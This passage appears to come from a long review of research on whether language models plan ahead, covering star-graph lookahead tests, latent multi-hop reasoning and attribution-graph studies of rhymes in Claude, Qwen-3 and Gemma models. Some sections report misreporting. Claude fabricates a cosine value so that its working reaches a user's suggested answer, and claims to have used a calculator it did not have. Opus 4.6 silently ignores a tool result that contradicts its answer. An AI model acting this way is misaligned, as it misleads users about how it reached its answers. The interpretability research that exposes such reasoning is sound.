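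This suggests that ordinary training on Sudoku doesn't teach a network to look as far ahead as it could. Extra layers make a longer chain of reasoning possible, but training on next-token loss may not teach the network to use them. I would be careful about extending this to large models, because the small Sudoku experiment had only 1,800 training puzzles, and a 32-layer network may need many more. Latent lookahead also gave mixed results in two pretrained language models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, which roughly matched their ordinary versions on mathematics and logic. Because the method uses many passes for one token, its scores don't measure what a single pass can do.

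### How many steps fit in one pass

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct count for large models. They define the number of steps as the number of links from the start to the goal, so the example with 7 and 9 takes three. They leave out paths of two, because a model can solve those by finding the goal's only neighbour. To compare graphs with different numbers of paths k, they convert accuracy into a skill score:

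skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A model counts as capable of a given number of steps if its score is clearly above chance for at least one value of k. The headline figures are therefore the largest number of steps at which a model still clearly beats chance, and its performance stops being reliable at fewer steps than that.

Each model was fine-tuned on paths of one length at a time and trained to output only the first stop. Qwen 2.5-7B could plan three steps ahead, the same as the small transformer with 1.6 million parameters. Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B reached four steps, and Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. Performance dropped abruptly beyond these limits. GPT-4o scored at least 0.96 on most five-step graphs but did no better than chance on any six-step graph. Larger models handled graphs with more paths much better, but planned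 only slightly further ahead.

OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it by prompting, with its separate reasoning switched off. The table gives the range of its skill scores across graphs with two to ten paths.

| Steps | No examples in the prompt | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
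| 5 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.36 to 0.76 |

With examples, the model was close to perfect only up to four steps but still above chance at seven, the highest count for a model that wasn't trained on the puzzle.

Learning the method seems to limit models more than carrying it out does. No model learned from training directly on six-, seven- or eight-step paths, but models that had learned five-step paths could solve some of the longer ones without further training. The small transformer still failed at four steps when it had 16 or 32 layers instead of eight. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on a mix of short and long problems and got them to search at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single pass. A model that has easy cases to start from can learn one lookup and then repeat it.

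Some evidence suggests that the successful models work backwards. When the small transformer succeeded, its attention concentrated on the links between the goal and the start, as expected if it was working back from the goal. When it failed, it spread its attention about evenly over all the paths. On longer graphs, 95% of the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were points on the correct path, as if the model had worked back from the goal but could not get all the way to the start.

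In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models to chain two, three or four facts. The number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, but the training data it needed grew exponentially. Starting with easier problems reduced the data requirement without removing it. This matches Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about learning from the final answer alone.

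Models largely avoid this problem when they write out their reasoning. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the path backwards solved 20-step graphs, the longest attempted, after only 20 training updates.

Newer experiments give similar counts on other puzzles. *SanSi* (2026) uses chains of people who each say that another person is lying or telling the truth, and the model must determine whether the last one tells the truth. It counts a chain length only if accuracy is at least 75% at that length and every shorter one, which is a stricter standard. Qwen3.5-4B, trained on chains of up to eight steps and answering in a single pass, reached five steps. Its accuracy was at chance on chains longer than those in training.

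*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) found the same weakness in a small transformer trained on a longer version of ProsQA. The model solved problems of the lengths it had trained on, but largely by relying on local features of the graph, and it did poorly on longer ones. When a puzzle has such features, a correct first move on a problem of familiar length is therefore weaker evidence of step-by-step lookahead. The star graph's identical paths are designed to remove those features.

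### Chaining facts from memory

In all these puzzles, the prompt contains the links. Chaining facts that the model has to recall is harder. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as what the state flower is of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The model has to get from Pushkin to 37, then to Nebraska, then to the goldenrod, and answer immediately without writing out the steps.

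| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. With four facts, every model was at or near chance.

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved their scores with the help of filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. This gave each model hundreds of extra columns in which to compute but no intermediate answers. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two facts and 18% on three. The filler scores therefore measure what a model can do without writing down its reasoning, which is more than it can do in one column. The Gemini scores are also less certain because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some answers may still have used hidden reasoning.

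Remembering the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included a table for each step and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 chained two or three steps perfectly and chained four steps more than 75% of the time. This is roughly the same range as GPT-5.4 on star graphs, though the tasks and the amount of extra text differ.

Smaller models do poorly on even two-step tasks unless trained on them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years, including two-step questions, where the answer depended on a second person the question didn't ask about. Every model answered the one-step questions almost perfectly. On the two-step questions, most scored close to chance, and only 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

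All these limits apply to models with a fixed number of layers. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which gives it more steps in sequence. SanSi, a looped model, managed three steps on the liar puzzles after one loop, six after two and 11 after four. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays press reports from September 2026, OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which may mean that it loops its layers. If it does, GPT-5.4's seven steps may be a poor guide to how far Astra can look ahead before writing a token.

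## Tracing a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can complete the carrot couplet without looking ahead, unlike a star graph. To find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku looks ahead anyway, Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation that led to "rabbit". They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing how features raised or lowered the activity of other features on the way to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them.

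### Replacing neurons with readable features

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from the features of a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which they train to reproduce the outputs of the model's feedforward layers. These features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and contributes to the feedforward output at that layer and every later one.

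If xₗ is the hidden state that layer l reads, the activations of that layer's features are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗxₗ),

where Wₗ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. The transcoder's imitation of the layer's output adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ, taken over all k ≤ l

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real output yₗ, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps nearly all features at zero on any one token, so few enough are active for a person to inspect. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

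The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features leave out a substantial part of what the feedforward layers compute.

### From features to a graph

Replacing the feedforward layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", but its errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts where the original model was right but not very confident. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time.

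They therefore build a more exact version for each prompt they study. They run the real model on the prompt, record what the features miss at each layer and position, and add those amounts back in as constants. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the hidden states at their values from that run. The result reproduces the real model's output exactly on that one prompt.

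Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The graph has an edge from feature s to feature t with strength

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every direct route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature for a rhyme sound has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature. It adds 1.5 to that feature's input. If another feature subtracts 0.4 and the threshold is 1, the total of 1.1 switches "rabbit" on.

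Besides features, the graph contains the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder missed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute strength of every edge and scale the edges entering each node to add up to one. If A is now the table of scaled strengths, the influence of each node on each other node is

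A + A² + A³ + …

A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes around nine in ten nodes. They then manually group features with similar roles, such as those that respond to "rabbit".

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its one-prompt replacement in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but their responses diverged considerably in later layers. To test a graph, researchers change features in the real model, up to a chosen layer, and let the remaining layers respond. Some agreement with the graph is automatic because fixed weights determine the direct effect of one feature on the next, so the real test is whether the effects further along, especially on the text, also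 match the graph.

In a simpler example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of any intervention, which limited how far they could fit the interpretation to the results.

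### The path from "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers expected the model to improvise, and Anthropic says they set out to show that it didn't plan. It is therefore unlikely that they found planning just because they were looking for it, although they did choose which examples to publish.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced the output "rabbit" backwards. Features active at "it", the end of the first line, activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". Those rhyme features activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The candidate features then strengthened "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme, which raised the probability of "rabbit". Other features in the full graph promoted words with an "ab" sound, to match "grab".

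The evidence for a plan is that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began and affected how it ended. The model hadn't yet settled on one word, since both candidates were active at once. These features also aren't specific to planning. The "green" feature that the researchers used in later tests came from another poem, and it responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings.

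The method takes attention patterns as given, so the graph can show that information moved from the line break to the end of the line, but not why attention retrieved it there. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap with induction heads, where the graph traces a repeated name to its earlier mention but omits the matching that directed attention to that mention. In the couplet, the graph doesn't show how the model detects that the line is about to end and that it's time to use the stored word. Hanna and Ameisen later found features in open models that help with this.

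### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues first kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and measured how interventions at the line break changed the probability of the final word. Suppressing planned words and rhyme sounds and adding different ones strongly affected the final word. Since the words before it stayed the same, the information stored at the line break must have influenced the ending directly, not just by changing the text that led up to it.

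The researchers then repeated the intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". It had an effect only at the line break. If the model were improvising, the intervention should have had an effect only just before the rhyme. The result also counts against the idea that adding a "green" vector makes the word "green" more likely wherever they add it.

But the method may have exaggerated the contrast between the line break and other positions. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues also normally keep attention patterns fixed during interventions. If the last position hardly attended to "hunger" in the original run, a change at "hunger" was unlikely to reach it. Neither point explains why adding "green" at "starving", right before the rhyme, had no effect.

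The interventions also set features to unnatural values. Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so Ameisen and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. When they add a feature, they often make it much more active than normal. They typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They suspect they need such strong changes because each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. The results therefore show that the line break can control the rhyme, but they don't measure how much it contributes when nobody intervenes.

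Jacopin considers the position test the sharpest evidence for planning in the poem, but points out that nobody outside Anthropic has checked it in full. Outsiders can't repeat it because Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. In open models, Maar and colleagues changed rhymes by steering at the end of the first line. Jacopin found no effect at the line break, and Ma and Rui found an effect there only in Gemma-3-27B.

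### Writing towards the rhyme

The tests with fixed wording show forward planning, but not whether the plan also shapes the words before the rhyme. To test that, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph, for "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break also appeared there. They promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which in turn promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit". This is backward planning, since a word the model hadn't yet written influenced a word three places before it.

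The researchers also let the model write the whole second line again, sampling 500 lines for each experiment. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". With "green" added, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in each poem, there were 50 cases, and sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points in either direction.

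In many of the successes, the rest of the line suits the new ending. After a first line about moonlight, adding the "rabbit" feature produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Others are more awkward, such as a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line listed among the successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

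Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word. This proportion is more relevant to how often Claude plans than the 70% figure, because adding a word at the line break can control the ending even if the model would have improvised without it.

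The second line has seven words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokenizer uses a separate token to mark a capital letter. If every word is one token, "rabbit" is the eighth token after the line break, which gives a lookahead horizon of seven tokens beyond the next one. Ma and Rui, who tested other models, found that their probes could no longer predict exact words at this distance in ordinary text. The verse form may explain the difference, because the first line limits the choice of rhyming word long before the model reaches that word. The couplet ends at "rabbit", so the experiment doesn't show whether the model can plan beyond one line.

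### A calculation worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues found a second case of a target shaping earlier text when Claude wrote out a calculation. The problem required Claude to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

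According to the graph, Claude had divided the 4 in the user's hint by 5, the number it would multiply by in the next step, to find an intermediate value that would lead to the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8, and suppressing those for "4 / 5 → 0.8" made an answer beginning with 8 less likely.

The written answer alone wouldn't have revealed this, because the cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 could pass for a rough estimate. The researchers therefore changed the suggested answer, and Claude consistently wrote steps that led to the new one. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, Claude always correctly found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever the user suggested. The graph for that problem showed that it had actually done the calculation.

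In a third version, Claude had to find the difficult cosine without a hint. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Claude therefore worked backwards when the prompt supplied a target, not whenever a calculation was too hard.

This meets the definition of backward planning, but it requires less of the model than the couplet does. The user supplied the target, and it stayed in the prompt, where every later pass could attend to it. In the couplet, Claude had to come up with "rabbit" itself and store it. The graph also doesn't show why Claude used the hint, because that depends on attention. The researchers built the example with a clear guess about what they would find, so it doesn't show that the method would catch such reasoning in ordinary use.

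### A word written without a plan

In another case from the same study, Claude seems not to have planned even a single word. In an experiment on safety training, the researchers asked it to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". The graph contained features for the separate letters, each of which contributed to the output "BOMB", but no sign that the model had combined them into the word before writing it.

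The model's mistakes fit this explanation. It almost always got the first three letters right, but had about a 10% chance of producing something like "BOMH" or "BOMBO". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model didn't determine its output in advance. So a model that stores a rhyme for a whole line can still improvise within a word, perhaps because it can find each letter without representing the whole word.

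This conclusion depends on something not appearing in the graphs, though, and the graphs miss a lot. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample that proves certain mechanisms exist. Anthropic says interpreting a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. The method is therefore much better for showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan than for estimating how often it does.

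### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic returned to the couplet in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a different method. They trained one copy of the model to turn a hidden state h into a written explanation z. They trained another copy to reconstruct the hidden state from the explanation alone. If r(z) is the reconstruction, training reduces

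‖h − r(z)‖².

An explanation scores well if it contains enough information to recover the hidden state. The explanation for the couplet's line break described a humorous verse that would probably end in "rabbit". It also misquoted the first line and included a sentence about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that such explanations can be wrong and recommends looking for broad themes and checking them by other methods.

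The word "rabbit" in the explanation is weak evidence on its own. The explaining model is a full language model, so it could guess "rabbit" even if the hidden state represented only carrots and a rhyme. Its training may have encouraged such guesses. Before the main training, the researchers taught it to imitate summaries of the information a language model would need to predict the next part of a text, and these summaries often described what was likely to come next.

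The steering experiment is more convincing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed a hidden state from each version and added the difference to the model's real hidden state at the line break. At high enough steering strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, at about equal rates. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

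Steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers acknowledge that a vector made from text about a mouse might simply promote the word "mouse". They couldn't rule this out by comparing positions, as Lindsey and colleagues had done for "green", because they steered only at the line break.

They also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, doing this at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning consistently produced "mouse". It didn't change what Opus 4.6 wrote, perhaps because the plan matters more at another layer or is spread over several tokens. The evidence for a single planning site is therefore stronger in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

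Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph on Opus 4.6 for a different problem. They gave it a simple calculation with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question, and they influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result did. If the graph is right, the model computed its answer before calling the tool and kept it until it replied. That would be forward planning across a whole tool call, though nothing in the graph suggests that the model chose the text in between to lead up to 491.

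## Feature circuits for planning in open models

Only Anthropic can trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Hanna and Ameisen traced them in five open Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to look for planning and see how it changes with size. Their attribution graphs work much like those for Claude, except that each transcoder approximates a single feedforward layer.

### Choosing "an" before the noun

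The researchers' simplest test requires a model to look one word past the next one. A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an", because the obvious noun is "accountant". They used 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". They put one solved example before each description so that the model would answer with an article and a noun.

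Every model chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" even when "an" was correct. Accuracy in the cases that needed "an" rose at 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 80% at 14 billion. The smaller models usually wrote the intended noun when the researchers supplied the correct article, so they could often predict the noun but didn't use it to choose the article.

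In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, the description activates features for accountants and accounting. These activate features that promote words beginning with "acc" and others that promote "an". As in Claude, the features for the planned word aren't specific to planning.

### Removing and strengthening the planned noun

To test these features on the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen needed a rule for finding them automatically. They counted a feature that was active at "is" as a planning feature if it promoted the noun or the noun's opening letters, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

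Researchers set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing made "an" less likely and multiplying made it much more likely, but neither had much effect on "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default, because the model would then need to represent the upcoming noun only when the article should be "an". Multiplying randomly chosen active features didn't improve the choice of article, though zeroing random features occasionally made it somewhat worse.

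Multiplying also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they already have a connection from the noun to the article. They seem to fail at an earlier step, activating the planning features. When they wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer active planning features than when they correctly wrote "an". The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had few in either.

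The "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, because its output vector points partly towards that word. Combined with a separate mechanism that promotes both articles, this would be enough to produce the right one. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again but froze all the others, leaving only the direct effect. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

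These tests measured the article ("a" or "an"), so they mainly concern backward planning. To test forward planning, the researchers separately strengthened the same features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features can therefore make a model write a particular noun, but they don't promote articles in every context where they are active.

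### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The second task involves subtraction. A model reads that there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and has to complete "Now, there" with "is 1". All the models wrote "are" correctly when more than one animal was left. The two smallest mostly failed to write "is", the 4-billion-parameter model did so slightly less often than chance, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models always got it right.

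The small models can do the subtraction. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-parameter model, and a 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers tested but did not trace, more often changed the number to suit the verb. After "is", they tended to write 1 even when several animals were left. Larger models seem more likely to make the number and verb agree, whichever comes first.

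Changing the planning features again affected only the less common form, "is". Features for the number 1 were common, but those for numbers above 3 were rarer. Hanna and Ameisen don't know whether the models lack such features or the transcoders missed them.

The same approach worked poorly in Spanish. After "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es", the model should output "el", because the noun is "pulpo" (octopus). Recall of "el" was high, but recall of "la" never exceeded 60%, and changing the planning features had little effect. The graphs contained few such features, and those few responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suggest that Qwen-3's Spanish is too weak, which seems likely because the task is otherwise almost the same as in English.

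Chinese, which Qwen models handle well, gave better results. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as in the English "a loaf of bread", and which one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences and replaced the planning features in one with those from another. The smallest model then switched to the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the largest did so in 52%. Direct effects accounted for about half of this, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Because the test used only ten sentences, it mainly suggests that this kind of planning isn't limited to English.

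### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A model might have learned "an accountant" as a single two-token word, in which case it wouldn't choose the article separately. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also plan. That reply isn't decisive, because "there is 1" is a common sequence too. Their stronger evidence is that when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40% of the time, so the noun doesn't depend on following its usual article.

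Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested the same choice without transcoders. They used three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and trained a classifier to tell from a token's vector whether the word begins with a vowel sound. They trained it on ordinary words like "apple" and "banana" and tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university", whose spelling is misleading. It got at least 95% of the exceptions right in every model, and nearly all the information lay along one direction.

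They then invented 500 tokens by sampling vectors that resembled those of real words, and varied only the component along this direction. They put each token in a Chinese sentence for the model to translate into English. As the component moved from the average for consonants to the average for vowels, the model switched from "a" to "an". The model had never seen these tokens, so it can't have memorized which article goes with each one. This is good evidence that the model uses a general rule, but not that it plans ahead, because the invented word was already in the prompt.

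A further experiment used ordinary Wikipedia text in which the noun hadn't appeared yet. A linear map predicted the word after the article from the hidden state just before the article, and the right word was among its top five predictions about 90% of the time. The researchers then found the direction in that hidden state corresponding to the upcoming word's first sound. Changing only this direction flipped 84 to 90% of the article choices. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the map was right 82% of the time, compared with 45% for randomly chosen positions, and the change flipped 86% of the choices.

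The intervention worked only in the last layers, where the model is about to write the article. The direction might therefore partly represent the choice between "a" and "an", not only the sound of the word that follows. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they haven't identified the exact computation.

They found this planning in models as small as the Qwen-3 models that always wrote "a", but they kept only passages in which the model had already predicted both the article and the next word correctly. A small model can apparently plan one word ahead when the next word is easy to predict, but may fail when it first has to work out the noun from a definition. The size at which this planning appears therefore depends on the difficulty of the task.

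### Deciding whether the next word fits

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses the word after next when it writes text with a fixed line width. After each word, it has to predict either the next word or a line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a passage with lines of up to 50 characters. The current line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The word needed ten characters, including its space and full stop, but only eight were left, so Claude predicted a line break.

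The model counts the characters in the current line, estimates the line width from earlier lines, and compares the two to find how much room is left. Some attention heads make the comparison by attending to the previous line break when the count gets close to the width. Several heads respond at different distances from the edge, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the remaining room.

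In the attribution graph, a feature for writing "aluminum" and a feature for being near the edge of the line both activate a third feature, which promotes a line break and suppresses "aluminum". This third feature is active only if the next word is too long to fit. Late in the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. In real text, such a boundary in three dimensions separated the two cases with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

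When Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's estimate of the remaining space, its prediction of a line break changed accordingly, which confirms the role of the character count. The evidence for the role of "aluminum" comes from the graph and from how the features respond to words of different lengths. If the graph is right, a word Claude will write after the line break helps cause the break, just as "accountant" helps cause "an".

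### Fetching a rhyme near the end of the line

Rhyme could require a much longer lookahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics, then had the smaller models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

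Researchers traced up to 100 successful couplets per model, working back from the rhyme word. One couplet pairs "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models usually begin the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark a line ending. Attention then brings the features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, where they stay active until the model writes "laid". The line-ending features then make the model stop.

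Strengthening the features for an approaching line ending made models rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". In all but the smallest model, suppressing these features cut the rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets the model had originally rhymed every time. Suppressing the line-ending features at the end of the first line reduced rhyming by a similar amount. Suppressing them after a completed rhyme made the model keep writing.

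They also found that suppressing the features for an approaching ending made five attention heads attend much less to the first line. Redirecting only those heads' attention away from the first line also reduced rhyming, though by 20 to 30 percentage points less than suppressing the features did. This helps explain what makes a model retrieve a rhyme when it does, which the Claude graphs couldn't show.

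### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

Next, Hanna and Ameisen tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for that line's rhyme by −3 and added features for another couplet's rhyme at seven times their normal strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly large effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed only 60% of the time without the intervention.

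The experiment shows where the model gets its rhyme, but not that it has chosen a word in advance. The researchers count the result as forward planning, but a model that improvises, choosing its rhyme at the last moment, would also have to look back at the first line for the sound. Changing how the model represents that sound would give it the wrong one in either case.

Backward planning is easier to test. The intervention changed the words before the rhyme, and in the two largest models the new line diverged from the original earlier than it did under random sampling. If the new words led up to the new rhyme, they should make that rhyme easier to produce. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and altered lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases.

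They also had the model complete the altered lines without steering. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the original lines. This gap could mean that the original wording makes the original rhyme more likely, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had selected couplets in which the model had rhymed successfully. They conclude that Qwen-3 models up to this size do little backward planning in verse, although results for the two largest models moved slightly in the expected direction.

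### Planning a short phrase

In a small minority of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote a phrase such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that such features plan a few words ahead but not the whole line.

They tested this on fragments from the TinyStories collection, which did not require a rhyme. For each model, they took the ten words with the most features of this kind and made those features three, five or seven times stronger. A program checked whether the continuation contained the word, Claude judged whether the continuation made sense up to that point, and the researchers judged whether the wording before the word had changed to suit it. Claude agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample.

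In the original continuation of one story about a girl named Mia, she saw a cat and followed it. Strengthening the "night" features produced "saw a cat in the night", and strengthening the "dream" features produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". But too much steering made some models repeat the word or insert it where it made no sense.

Larger models wrote the target word more often and were more likely to adapt the phrase before it, but at most 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's continuations met all three conditions. The researchers suggest, though they are quite uncertain, that these features may promote common phrases that end in the target word. That would be a modest kind of backward planning, over two or three words.

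### Planning and improvising in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that could find a planned word at any distance, without a separate probe for each task. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's output from that output rather than from the layer's input. A feature has to meet two criteria to count as a planning feature.

The first condition is that the feature encodes a later token. If the researchers convert the feature's output vector directly into scores for the vocabulary, the later token has to rank near the top. The second condition is the suppression test. Suppressing the feature early on has to change the next token, alter the words in between and remove the later token.

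Testing everything would be too slow. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens has over 40 million combinations of feature and position. The researchers therefore search in stages:

1. They find the smallest set of features that can keep the next token's probability at 60% or more of its original value when they switch off everything else. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
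2. They keep only features that encode some later token, and group those at the same layer and position that encode the same one.
3. They suppress each group and see whether the text changes in the required ways.
4. For groups that pass, they look for the earliest position at which the plan matters. They test the remaining groups for improvisation.

Gemma was also tested on the carrot couplet from the Claude study. It followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both criteria at any point in the line. The circuit for "habit" combined features for sounds such as "et" with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab". Features for "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. Gemma therefore seems to have chosen a word that fit both the sound and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line, much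 as Anthropic had originally expected Claude to do.

The criteria could still miss some planning. A model that stores "habit" early but doesn't use it to choose the words in between would fail the second criterion. The search also starts from features that affect the next token, so it misses information the model stores only for later use. The result is good evidence against backward planning in this couplet, but it doesn't rule out forward planning.

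### Sorting by the second element

The same model did plan on some programming tasks. In one, it had to write a function that sorts pairs such as ('English', 88) by their second value. Python numbers the elements of a pair from zero, so the second one is number 1. Gemma had written "return sorted(marks" and correctly continued with:

`, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Gemma was writing a function that sorts pairs. The next token was a comma, and a "1" came eight tokens after it. Without the comma and the code that follows it, the function would sort the pairs by their first value. A feature active at the word "sorted" already encoded "1". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for "1", Gemma wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and ended the function, which then failed its tests. According to them, the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

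The result meets both criteria, and the model can't have copied the "1" from the prompt, because that digit doesn't appear there. But the prompt includes an instruction to use the "second value". The feature might represent that instruction, in which case suppressing the feature would remove the information about how to sort the list. The instruction would still be a goal that shapes the code, but the model would have taken it from the prompt rather than chosen a token eight places ahead.

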